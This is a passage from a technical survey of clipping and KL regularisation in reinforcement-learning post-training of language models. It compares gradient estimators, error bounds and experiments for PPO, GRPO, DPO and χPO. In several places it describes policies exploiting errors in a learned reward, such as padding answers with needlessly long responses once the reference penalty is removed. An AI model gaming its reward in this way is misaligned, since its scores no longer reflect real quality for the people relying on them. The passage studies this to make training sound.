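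β still affects how much the choice of τ matters. Suppose the magnitudes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 nats. The 86th percentile is then 9.8 nats, and the τ-dependent part of the bound is 2.1β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.21, three times the 0.070 of sampling error that remains whatever the threshold. At β = 0.001 it is 0.002, and hardly any choice of τ would make a noticeable difference. β also affects τ indirectly, since a policy trained with a weak penalty usually ends up with larger log-ratios, and the same percentile then falls at a higher value.

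### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes independent prompts, independent responses from the current policy to each prompt, and rewards between 0 and 1. The average size of the log-ratio must be finite, which is a much weaker condition than a bounded log-ratio and permits heavy tails. For the reward-shift term, the reward model's training distribution must also cover everything the policy might produce.

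The theorem applies only if the developer chooses both the policy and the threshold τ before seeing the sample. The rule doesn't meet the condition on τ, because it calculates τ from the same log-ratios that go into the average. Tang, Chen and He therefore call the procedure a heuristic unless the developer sets τ using a separate sample or extends the proof to cover all thresholds at once.

A second theorem relaxes the condition on the policy but adds a complexity term to the logarithm inside α. For a developer who picks the best of M existing checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in training), this term is log M. With 20 checkpoints, α rises modestly in the example above, from 0.070 to 0.095, and the clipped share rises from 14% to 19%.

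For training on the sample, the paper models the late stage of gradient descent as random motion around a stable optimum, with constant noise and a loss that is quadratic near that optimum. The complexity term then typically grows with the number of parameters. If that term were a million, 1,000 prompts would give an α of about 34, which is useless for rewards that never exceed 1. The result is therefore more convincing for measuring a finished policy than for training one.

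### Why the best bound may not give the best training

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst distribution that fits in the range, and real log-ratios may be far less noisy. In the example with one response in 1,000 at a log-ratio of 500, the rule sets τ = 1 for any sample of ordinary size. It would stop clipping the rare response only when 2α fell below 0.001, which takes about 20 million prompts with four responses each. Yet the unclipped estimate has lower mean squared error beyond roughly 1,000 responses. A rule based on the measured variance would clip much less here.

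For very small samples, the rule removes the penalty altogether. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, 2α exceeds 1 when there are 19 or fewer prompts, and the optimal threshold is then zero. Clipping at zero makes every log-ratio zero, so the policy trains on reward alone. This minimises the bound, but few developers would want to drop the KL penalty because a batch was small.

A more serious problem is that the policy changes in response to the clipped penalty. If the developer recalculates τ during training, a policy that always gives one response with a log-ratio of 50 does receive the full penalty, because τ also rises to 50. But suppose the policy gives that response only 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If the response has a reward of 1 and the reference model's average reward is 0.3, the policy's average reward is 0.37. At β = 0.1 the true penalty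 is 0.47, so the policy's true score is −0.10, well below the reference model's 0.30. However, the 86th percentile of the magnitudes is only 0.1 nats. After clipping, the penalty is slightly negative and the score is 0.38, so training would favour this policy over the reference model. Up to 14% of the policy's responses can be arbitrarily far from the reference model without raising the threshold.

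The bound also applies to the value of the objective, but training uses its gradient. An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still have a useless gradient, and clipping can make the gradient worse.

### What the clip does to the gradient

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, split the gradient of an average over the policy's own responses into two parts. For a penalty f on each response,

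∇E[f] = E[ ∇f ] + E[ f · ∇ log π(y|x) ].

The first part of the gradient comes from the change in f, and the second from the change in how often each response occurs. When f is the unclipped log-ratio, the first part averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the second part is the exact gradient of the KL divergence.

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts, one from the change in each response's log-ratio and one from the change in how often each response is sampled. If developers put the penalty in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and computes only the second part. Adding it to the loss and differentiating through it gives only the first part, which averages to zero for the plain log-ratio. Adding the plain log-ratio to the loss therefore has no regularising effect on average, even though it is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos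 (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found errors of this type in open-source projects and published pseudocode. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also warns that loss terms estimated from sampled responses are biased, because the average depends on the policy.

Two other common estimators are k2, which is half the squared log-ratio, ½ℓ², and k3, which is e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ. k3 has the same average as ℓ when the policy can produce every response the reference model can, and it is usually less noisy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares all these options by the coefficient that multiplies ∇ log π(y|x) for a sampled response. A larger coefficient means the penalty pushes that response's probability down harder. This method extends easily to clipped penalties. The table uses τ = 10 and omits β.

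| Penalty | ℓ = −5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ in the reward, or ½ℓ² as a loss | −5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Clipped ℓ in the reward | −5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Clipped ℓ in both the reward and the loss | −4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Clipped ℓ as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the square of clipped ℓ, as a loss | −5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss, no clip | −147 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The top row is the exact KL gradient. Clipping the log-ratio in the reward changes this gradient only beyond the threshold, where the coefficient stays at 10 however large the log-ratio becomes. The resulting gradient is biased but still points in the right direction. It is also not quite the gradient of the clipped objective, because that gradient requires the clipped term in both places. Adding a constant to every coefficient doesn't change the average gradient, so the third row is equivalent to −5, 1, 5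 and 9. The clipped-reward gradient therefore differs from the gradient of the clipped objective only beyond the threshold, by one unit.

Half the square of the clipped log-ratio has no gradient beyond the threshold. The penalty therefore doesn't directly push the responses furthest from the reference model back towards it, while the reward can keep raising their probability. Under the quantile rule, this would apply to 14% of the responses in the worked example.

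Adding a clipped log-ratio to the loss raises, on average, the probability of the responses the penalty is meant to restrain. The gradient coefficient is 1 inside the range and 0 beyond it. Subtracting 1 from every coefficient doesn't change the average gradient, and it leaves 0 inside the range and −1 beyond it, so minimizing the loss makes responses beyond the range more likely. Suppose a policy gives response A, which is inside the range, a probability of 86%, and response B, which is far above it, 14%. If each has its own logit, one average gradient step of size 1 on this loss raises B to 17%. Without the clip, the average step would be zero.

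k3 as a loss has a soft cap of its own. Its coefficient is 1 − e^(−ℓ), which never exceeds 1, so a log-ratio of 20 produces hardly more push than one of 5. In the other direction the coefficient grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues' point that k3 is too weak when the policy has moved far above the reference model therefore resembles the objection to a low clipping threshold. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice, such as one token, this loss follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but in combination with a reward it leads to a different optimum.

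### How much the bias matters in practice

The available experiments compare estimators rather than clipping thresholds, so they provide only indirect evidence about a clipped penalty. They suggest that the form of the penalty matters little while the policy stays close to the reference model, but much more once it has moved away. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 as a loss gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence as using a correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it little. Gradients that also counted a token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster still. A fixed threshold of about 10 would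 rarely take effect in the first setting but often would in the second, where an error in the gradient does the most harm.

Shah and colleagues tested the log-ratio and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Using the log-ratio as a loss made training unstable at several values of β, although its average gradient is zero. They suggest that the noise it adds causes the instability. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of β they tried. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward and with k3 as a loss.

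Of the two stable options, putting the log-ratio in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, worked better. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Both models benefited, but whether the advantage was larger on familiar or unfamiliar tasks seems to depend on the model. Lower values of β also gave better results, and in a separate test on code reasoning the model did best with no KL penalty. For tasks with checkable answers, an imprecise penalty may thus do less harm than one that is too strong. The penalty matters more in preference training, because the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward.

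*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or refining a whole sequence. With the log-ratio as a loss, the estimated KL divergence became strongly negative and the gradient grew uncontrollably. A true KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate was no longer useful. Training stayed smooth with the squared log-ratio.

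Two papers from 2026 modify k3 to give both the right average and the right gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the value of k3 but uses the gradient of the squared log-ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, which supplies the missing part of Shah's formula. Multiplying a clipped log-ratio by the same ratio would give the exact gradient of the clipped objective, but it would not recover the part of the KL penalty that the clip removed.

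All of these corrections assume that the responses come from the current policy. In large training runs they often come from a slightly older copy, because developers generate text and update the model in parallel or reuse each batch for several updates. Shah and colleagues note that all four of their options are then biased. The usual remedy is to weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights each estimator needs. According to Liu and colleagues, developers commonly leave these weights out when the penalty is in the loss. Weights for whole responses can be extremely noisy, since each is a product over all the tokens. The error bound of Tang, Chen and He does not cover older samples,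 so if a developer used their rule in such a run, α would not include the error from those samples.

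## How does this differ from the clipping in PPO and GRPO?

PPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning methods that developers most often use on language models, clip the weight that corrects for responses from an older copy of the policy. That weight is also a ratio of two probabilities, so it is easy to confuse with the ratio to the reference model. Its denominator is π_old, the policy that generated the current batch of responses. For token t, the ratio is

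ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

Developers generate a batch with π_old, make one or more gradient updates on it, then replace π_old with the updated policy and generate a new batch. Every ratio therefore starts again at 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping leaves the gradient unchanged while the two policies are identical, so it never takes effect if a developer makes only one update per batch.

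The clip in PPO and GRPO thus affects how fast the policy moves, while a cap on the log-ratio ℓ concerns how far it has moved since training began. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08. With the usual limit of 20%, its probability can rise by only 0.016 before the clip takes effect. These increases compound, as with the snapshots in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, so after ten batches with the full increase, the probability would be about 0.50.

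### The clipped objective

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to each prompt. The advantage A of a response is its reward minus the average reward of its group, so it is positive for better-than-average responses and negative for the rest. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to help estimate a separate advantage for each token. Both methods maximise the average over tokens of

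min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where the clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

GRPO usually subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so one objective can contain both the ratio to π_old and the ratio to π_ref, as in *AIS* (2026). The standard objective clips only the ratio to π_old. When this clip takes effect on a token, only the KL penalty contributes to that token's gradient, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) notes. Clipping the log-ratio inside the KL penalty, as in the previous section, is a separate change.

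### The four combinations of advantage and ratio

The minimum in the formula makes the clip depend on the sign of the advantage. The table shows the result for ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1 or −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Term in the objective | Range of the term | Where the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1 | min(ρ, 1.2) | 1 to 1.2 | Above a ratio of 1.2 |
| 1 | Below 1 | ρ | 0 to 1 | Nowhere |
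| −1 | Below 1 | −max(ρ, 0.8) | −1 to −0.8 | Below a ratio of 0.8 |
| −1 | Above 1 | −ρ | −1 downwards, with no limit | Nowhere |

In the first and third rows, the policy has moved in the direction the advantage favours, and the clip removes the incentive to go further once it has moved far enough. In the other two rows, it has moved the wrong way, and the gradient remains so that training can correct the mistake. According to *iGRPO* (2026), the gradient remains if the advantage is positive or zero and the ratio is at most 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is at least 1 − ε. The one-sided cap min(Δ, c) on the reward gap in DPO follows the same logic, but a two-sided cap on the log-ratio removes the gradient beyond its limits whether the response is good or bad.

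Keeping the correction leaves the gradient in the last row unbounded. The gradient of an unclipped term is ρ · A · ∇ log π(y_t | …), so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 40 contributes a gradient 40 times as large as it would at a ratio of 1. The second row is also unclipped, but its ratio lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot make the gradient larger.

Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* that the unbounded case is more harmful in GRPO than in PPO. A response with a wrong final answer may contain many sound steps, and GRPO gives all of them the same negative advantage. If one of those steps has since become much more probable, training suppresses it with a very large update. Their method, ABC-GRPO, clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage.

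Large ratios were rare when they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The average ratio was 1.0002, and only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest was about 40.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token can reach a ratio of 40.5 only if its probability was below 2.5% when the policy generated it. Responses of at least 1,024 tokens made up 64% of the samples but 84% of the cases in which a token with a negative advantage had a ratio above 1.2.

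ABC-GRPO reached an average accuracy of 38.3% on 100 competition problems, compared with 34.5% for ordinary GRPO, with 64 attempts per problem. The model solved 70.3% of the problems at least once after ABC-GRPO and 59.4% after GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 61.1%, so GRPO made the model more accurate on average but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve. ABC-GRPO also kept the model's outputs much more varied, with an entropy of 0.39 nats compared with 0.036 for GRPO.

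It is less clear that the missing limit was the cause. The comparisons below vary the two limits that GRPO lacks.

| Upper limit when the advantage is negative | Lower limit when the advantage is positive | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | None | 34.5% |
| 3 (dual-clip PPO) | None | 34.5% |
| 1.2 | None | 37.7% |
| None | 0.8 | 32.6% |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 33.7% |
| 1.2 (ABC-GRPO) | 0.8 | 38.3% |

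Upper limits of 3 and 1.3 did not improve accuracy, although either would have stopped the token with a ratio of 40. This suggests that unbounded updates were not the main problem. With a limit of 1.3, entropy also fell to 0.045, close to GRPO's level. Liu and Chen nevertheless conclude that having a finite limit matters more than its value. Their results fit better with some benefit from a very tight limit, or with chance differences between runs, since they trained with one random seed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves the last row unbounded and raises the upper limit for positive advantages to 1.28, reached 36.5%, which was not significantly different from ABC-GRPO's result.

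Their worked example gives the update for a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1 as −5 in GRPO, −3 in dual-clip PPO and −1.2 in ABC-GRPO, but these are values of the term in the objective. The last two are constants, so their gradient is zero, and this term does not correct a token that has become five times as probable in a bad response. The lower limit for positive advantages likewise removes the gradient when a token in a good response has a ratio below that limit, which may be why adding it to ordinary GRPO reduced accuracy.

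### When the two ratios coincide

The log-ratio to the reference model is the sum of two parts:

log(π/π_ref) = log(π/π_old) + log(π_old/π_ref).

The log-ratio to the reference model is the sum of the change since the current batch began and the change before that. The clip in PPO and GRPO acts only on the first part. If the developer resets the reference model to the latest policy at the start of every batch, the second part is zero and the two ratios are equal. A cap on the log-ratio to the reference would then also start afresh with each batch, and would no longer limit the total distance from the original model.

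*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer might want such resets. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty must be weak, or the policy cannot improve much. But a weakly restrained policy can lose its best responses during training, even while its average reward rises.

For example, suppose a policy chooses among three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and their probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%. Each response has its own logit, and training takes one exact policy-gradient step of size 1 without a penalty. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the probability of the best response falls from 10% to 9.7%. The second-best response is far more common, so its logit rises faster and the best response loses probability. As the best response becomes rarer, it has less influence on the gradient.

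Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this can make training exponentially slow. In their construction, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. Plain policy-gradient training then drives the probability of that response so low that recovery takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√e, where e is the permitted shortfall in reward. The result holds for exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty towards the starting model.

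Their remedy is to solve a series of easier problems. In round t, the current policy π_t becomes the reference, and training aims for the policy

π*_t(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r(x,y)),

where η = 1/β. This is the optimal policy from the DPO derivation with π_t in place of the original reference. In the example above with η = 1, the target gives the best response a probability of 12.4%, so it gains rather than loses.

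If every round reached its target exactly, the shortfall after t rounds would be at most log(C)/(ηt), where C measures how many samples it takes to get a best response from the starting model. For C = 6 and η = 1, 36 rounds would bring the shortfall below 0.05. The final policy would be the same as the optimum of a single fixed-reference problem with β = 1/36, but the path to it would differ, because the strong penalty in each round keeps the policy close to a reference that still produces the best responses.

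According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the training procedures of DeepSeek and ProRL reset the reference periodically, and the methods behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 reset it by putting the latest policy in the denominator of their log-ratio. Online DPO draws new response pairs from the current policy but does not reset the reference, so it still measures their log-ratios against the original model.

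The sampling policy and the reference also serve different purposes even when they are the same model. One version of the algorithm draws fresh responses before every gradient step, so it has no ratio to correct for old samples and nothing to clip. Its proof, however, still requires a strong KL penalty towards π_t.

### What clipping adds to regularisation

Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse simplified versions of PPO with and without a clip to separate the effects of clipping and regularisation. Both versions use resets and a KL penalty. The version without a clip, PPO-NoClip, reaches a near-optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only as 1/e³, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers policies with a trainable linear layer on top of fixed features. For these policies, a strong enough penalty keeps every ratio to π_t below a constant, so a wide enough clip would never take effect.

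There is no such assurance when all of a neural network's parameters can change, and clipping then has a statistical benefit. Suppose one response in a batch of 1,000 has a reward of 1 and a ratio of 500. That response adds 0.5 to the estimated average reward, but only 0.0074 if the ratio is clipped at 7.4. With clipping, the batch size that the theory requires depends on the chosen limits instead of the largest ratio that training produces.

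The clip does not make the optimisation easier, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues warn that it may do the opposite, because the objective has a kink at each limit. Their theorem for the clipped version, PPO-Lite, assumes that some procedure has already found a nearly optimal policy for each round. They do not analyse how gradient descent would find one when the clip is active.

The theorem requires limits 1 − τ₋ and 1 + τ₊ that satisfy

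1 − τ₋ ≤ exp(−2ηR_max) and 1 + τ₊ ≥ exp(2ηR_max).

This condition ensures that the clip leaves the target policy alone. The argument takes three steps.

1. The target's ratio to π_t is exp(ηr) divided by the average of exp(ηr) over responses from π_t.
2. Rewards in this theorem lie between −R_max and R_max, so the numerator and denominator both lie between exp(−ηR_max) and exp(ηR_max). Their quotient lies between exp(−2ηR_max) and exp(2ηR_max), which is inside the limits.
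3. The target's score is therefore the same with and without the clip. For every other policy, the minimum in the objective can only lower the score, so the target remains the best policy.

The 2R_max threshold in χPO has a similar purpose, since it leaves the optimal policy's reward gap unchanged. In PPO-Lite, however, the limits depend on the penalty's strength. With R_max = 1 and β = 1, the narrowest permitted interval is 0.135 to 7.39. At β = 0.1, its upper end is about 485 million, so the clip would hardly ever take effect. A stronger penalty allows a tighter clip, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend tuning the two together.

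PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would meet the condition only if β were at least about 11 times R_max, far above the values in the experiments described so far. But the comparison is rough because the theory treats a whole response as one choice, while PPO and GRPO clip each token. If every token in a 200-token response had a ratio of 1.2, the whole response's ratio would be about 7 × 10^15.

PPO-Lite uses the same minimum as PPO, so the term for a response with a negative reward and a very large ratio still has no limit. The theorem's proof handles such responses through the KL penalty, which lowers the score of policies with many of them. In a finite batch, these terms can only make such a policy look worse. A policy can therefore be learnable from a limited sample without the extra limit that Liu and Chen add. However, the proof concerns the value of the objective and does not rule out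 noisy gradients.

### Symmetric limits on different scales

Clipping the log-ratio to between −ξ and ξ keeps the ratio between e^(−ξ) and e^ξ. These limits are symmetric on the logarithmic scale but not around 1. With ξ = 2, the ratio can range from 0.135 to 7.39, so the probability can be divided or multiplied by up to 7.39. PPO's limits on the ratio, 1 − ε and 1 + ε, are symmetric around 1, so using 0.2 as the log-ratio threshold gives a different interval from PPO with ε = 0.2.

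## What has been measured when log-ratios are clipped?

Experiments provide little direct evidence about clipping the log-ratio to the reference model. In the best-known experiment, χPO resisted overoptimisation much better than DPO, but χPO combines a clip with a new link function, so the result does not isolate the clip's effect. Researchers have tested a few related methods with and without clipping, but those clips limit other quantities, such as the change in the policy since its last snapshot. Several teams have trained successfully without a clip.

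### The χPO experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and a label for the better one. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned on the task with supervised learning. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,900 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,450 steps per pass through the data, with a learning rate of 10^(−6). GPT-4o then judged each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset, with each pair presented in random order.

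The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won at the end of training, with the standard error over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
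| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally at β = 0.05 with one training pass, which Huang and colleagues regard as the standard setup for DPO. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points from using only 512 posts. DPO and χPO differ more when training is longer or β is smaller. After four passes at β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time, a difference too large for noise to plausibly explain.

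The team also measured win rates every 250 steps during a two-pass run. DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. χPO's kept rising and levelled off during the second pass. At the same β, the χPO policy had a much lower KL divergence from the reference model than the DPO policy.

Using the same β for both methods somewhat favours χPO, because there β sets the strength of a χ² penalty as well as a KL penalty, so the policy should stay closer to the reference model. A developer using DPO would try larger values of β and stop training before quality declined. The methods' best results in the table, 56.5% and 55.8%, are nearly the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but weak evidence that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

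Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but they published results for only two values, which differ by a factor of ten. The table also omits the starting model's win rate, so readers can't tell whether the 48.0% that χPO scored after four passes is better or worse than no preference training.

χPO had an advantage in tuning too. Its experimental link function has two extra parameters, and for each β the team searched over four combinations of them, with no equivalent search for DPO. This could easily produce a difference of a point or two, though not one of 50 points.

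These results come from a February 2025 paper and one small model writing summaries of at most 200 tokens. They are early evidence and may not apply to models that write much longer responses.

### How close the runs came to the clip

The link function in these runs was exp(clip(α·ℓ)) + γ·ℓ, where the clip kept α·ℓ between −88 and 20 to prevent underflow and instability. Huang and colleagues don't report how often either limit took effect.

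The lower limit has practically no influence on the objective, since clipping a more negative value changes the implicit reward by less than 10^(−38).

The upper limit applies to α·ℓ, so the log-ratio at which it takes effect depends on α. Huang and colleagues searched over α = 1/4 and α = 1. With α = 1/4, a log-ratio has to reach 80 before the clip changes anything. (Their list of settings gives α as 1.25 and 2.00. These match the searched values if the list shows 1 + α, which is the order of the divergence that the link function corresponds to.)

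The next table compares three levels of the log-ratio for each setting, assuming that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first is the highest log-ratio that the optimal policy could have. The second is where a cap of 2 on the reward gap would take effect if only the chosen response's log-ratio rose from zero. The third is where the experiments' clip takes effect.

| β | Passes | α | γ | Optimal policy, at most | Gap cap of 2 | Clip in the runs |
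|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 80 |

Only the run with two passes at β = 0.05 used the link function from the χPO theorem. In that run, a response that reaches the clip is roughly 27 million times more probable than it could be under the optimal policy.

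The other runs used a weaker penalty, which grows with the fourth root of the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues found this version easier to optimise. They expect it to have a similar guarantee, though with an error that shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows.

A pair would rarely reach the clip through its own gradient. The sigmoid factor σ(−Δ) falls below 1% when the chosen response's log-ratio reaches about 4.5 in the second row of the table, and between 17 and 27 in the others. For the log-ratio to continue to 20 or 80, it would have to be raised by updates on other pairs or by one badly unstable step.

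If a rejected response reached the upper limit when β = 0.05, its implicit reward would be 0.05 · e^20, or about 24 million, and the loss on that one pair would be about as large. That loss is finite, but it would still far outweigh the rest of the batch. In fp16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, or about e^11.1, the exponential would overflow well before the clip took effect. So the clip in these runs guards against overflow in formats with a wide range but hardly restrains the policy.

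### Which part of χPO made the difference

It is unclear whether the experiments also included the cap on the reward gap from the χPO theorem. Huang and colleagues say they put the modified link function into their published algorithm, which contains that cap. But they list no threshold for it among their settings, and they say they do not know R_max.

This omission matters because a cap on the gap could have affected training. With a threshold of 2, the cap would take effect at a log-ratio of 24 in the β = 0.005 runs, well below the numerical clip at 80. A fair number of pairs might reach 24 over four passes. If the software applied the cap, it may explain part of χPO's robustness.

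The exponential in the link function is still the more likely explanation. In the β = 0.005 runs, γ was 0.1, so the coefficient on the plain log-ratio was only 0.0005, a tenth of DPO's. On its own, such a small coefficient would let the policy move even further than it did under DPO, which had already collapsed. The exponential compensates by growing quickly. A rise of about 27 nats in the chosen response's log-ratio brings the pair's weight below 1%, whereas DPO with the same β needs a difference of about 920 nats between the two responses' log-ratios.

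Measuring the clip's effect would require running DPO and χPO each with and without it, and recording how many pairs it affected. The experiment has no DPO run with a clip and no reported χPO run without one. The RePO++ results described earlier come a little closer to isolating the effect of clipping, but that loss also raises the weight of every pair below its cap, so its modest gains over DPO also reflect two changes.

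### Switching a clip off

*Proximal Preference Optimization* includes the kind of comparison that the χPO experiment lacks, but it clips a different ratio. Liu and colleagues divide a response's current probability by its probability under a recent snapshot, clip the result, and multiply the response's implicit reward in the DPO gap by it. They also add a KL penalty towards the reference model. In the ablation, they removed one component at a time and trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, on a dialogue dataset.

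The study used 400 training pairs, 100 test pairs and a β of 0.2. It clipped the multiplier to between 0.85 and 1.15 and updated the policy three times on each batch before taking a new snapshot. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs for which the implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly.

| Version | Accuracy | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| Clip and KL penalty | about 56% | about 0.79 |
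| Clip, no KL penalty | about 59% | about 0.92 |
| KL penalty, no clip | about 48% | about 60.9 |

The accuracies are too close to tell apart, since 100 test pairs give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But only the version without the clip reached a divergence of 60.9 nats per token, which means that the model had broken down. Neither the KL penalty nor gradient-norm clipping, a common precaution that limited the overall size of the gradient to 1 in every run, kept its policy near the reference model.

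The breakdown seems to come from the multiplier, which the method itself introduces. Ordinary DPO has no multiplier, and in the same study it finished with a divergence of only 1.125 nats per token and an accuracy of 56%. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that DPO needs a clip.

The formula suggests how the multiplier could cause this. Write ρ for the multiplier and βℓ for the implicit reward. The derivative of their product with respect to the response's log-probability is

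ρ · β · (1 + ℓ).

In DPO the corresponding derivative is β, which is positive. Here, if the software differentiates through the multiplier as the formula implies, the derivative becomes negative once ℓ drops below −1. If the chosen response has a log-ratio of −5, for example, the derivative is −4ρβ, and the unclipped loss can be lowered by making the chosen response even less probable. Log-ratios below −1 are not unusual, because chosen responses often lose probability under DPO. When the clip holds the multiplier constant, the derivative is positive again and the loss pushes the chosen response's probability back up, so the clip corrects a fault that ordinary DPO does not have.

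With the clip, accuracy rose from 51% with one update per batch to 56% with three, but training collapsed again with five, and the divergence exceeded 60. According to the paper's theory, the best number of updates for this clip is about 6.7. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to ratios drifting outside the clipping range, where their gradients vanish. But vanishing gradients would slow the policy down, and can't by themselves drive it away from the reference model.

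As the clip width ε increased from 0.05 to 0.30, the average reward gap and the KL divergence both rose steadily, as expected from a looser limit. Accuracy was highest at about 0.15, but there were too few test pairs to make this a reliable recommendation. These limits are also much tighter than the thresholds for log-ratios to the reference model. With ε = 0.15, the upper limit takes effect when the log-probability of a whole response has risen by 0.14 nats since the last snapshot, an average of 0.0014 nats per token for a 100-token response.

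In the wider comparison, with three models and three datasets, the method ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO in six of nine cases, tied in one and did worse in two. Both losses were on Orca, a set of reasoning problems. The larger was with a 355-million-parameter model, where the method ranked 63% of pairs correctly and DPO ranked 77%. Liu and colleagues write that their two methods consistently take the top two places, but these figures contradict that. They recommend their second method, which measures rewards against a running average, for models above 300 million parameters.

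### Clips on token differences and regression weights

Clipping can also act on single tokens. In the method of *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a model generates a response to a prompt, and the software then computes each token's probability twice, with and without a hint added to the prompt. The difference between the two log-probabilities is a log-ratio, with the hinted model in place of the usual reference. It indicates how much the hint favours or disfavours the token, and the model trains on it.

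Some of the log-ratios were extreme, as they also are when a DPO-trained model's token probabilities are compared with the reference model's. In a test where the model learned to use tools, the average response kept getting longer during training. By the end, 50% of responses hit the length limit without clipping, compared with 20% with clipping.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of training with and without a clip on token log-ratios, and the clip did better. But the comparison measures runaway length, not quality, and one response in five was still too long with the clip. The hinted model also shares its parameters with the model being trained, so it changes during training. Log-ratios against a fixed reference model may therefore behave differently over a long run.

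A third kind of clip limits the weight of each sampled response. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) turns reinforcement learning into a weighted regression that gives more weight to responses with a higher advantage. Without a limit, one response with an unusually high reward could dominate the update. Among the thresholds tested, 20 gave the best results, and a 2019 regression method by Peng and colleagues used the same value.

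The χPO experiments also use the number 20, but on a different scale. They limit the exponent to 20, so the exponential can be as large as 485 million. The regression method limits the weight itself to 20, which is the exponential of about 3.0. The regression clip is therefore far tighter, and its log-scale limit happens to be close to the highest log-ratio that the χPO theory allows when R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. A developer who copied the number from one method to the other would get either almost no clipping or far too much.

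The regression experiments also varied the reference model's influence. Reducing it raised measured performance and made responses longer. When it was removed entirely, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never produced the token that ends a response. A policy can still drift far through many updates of ordinary size, so limiting the weight of single samples does not replace the reference model.

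### Training without a clip

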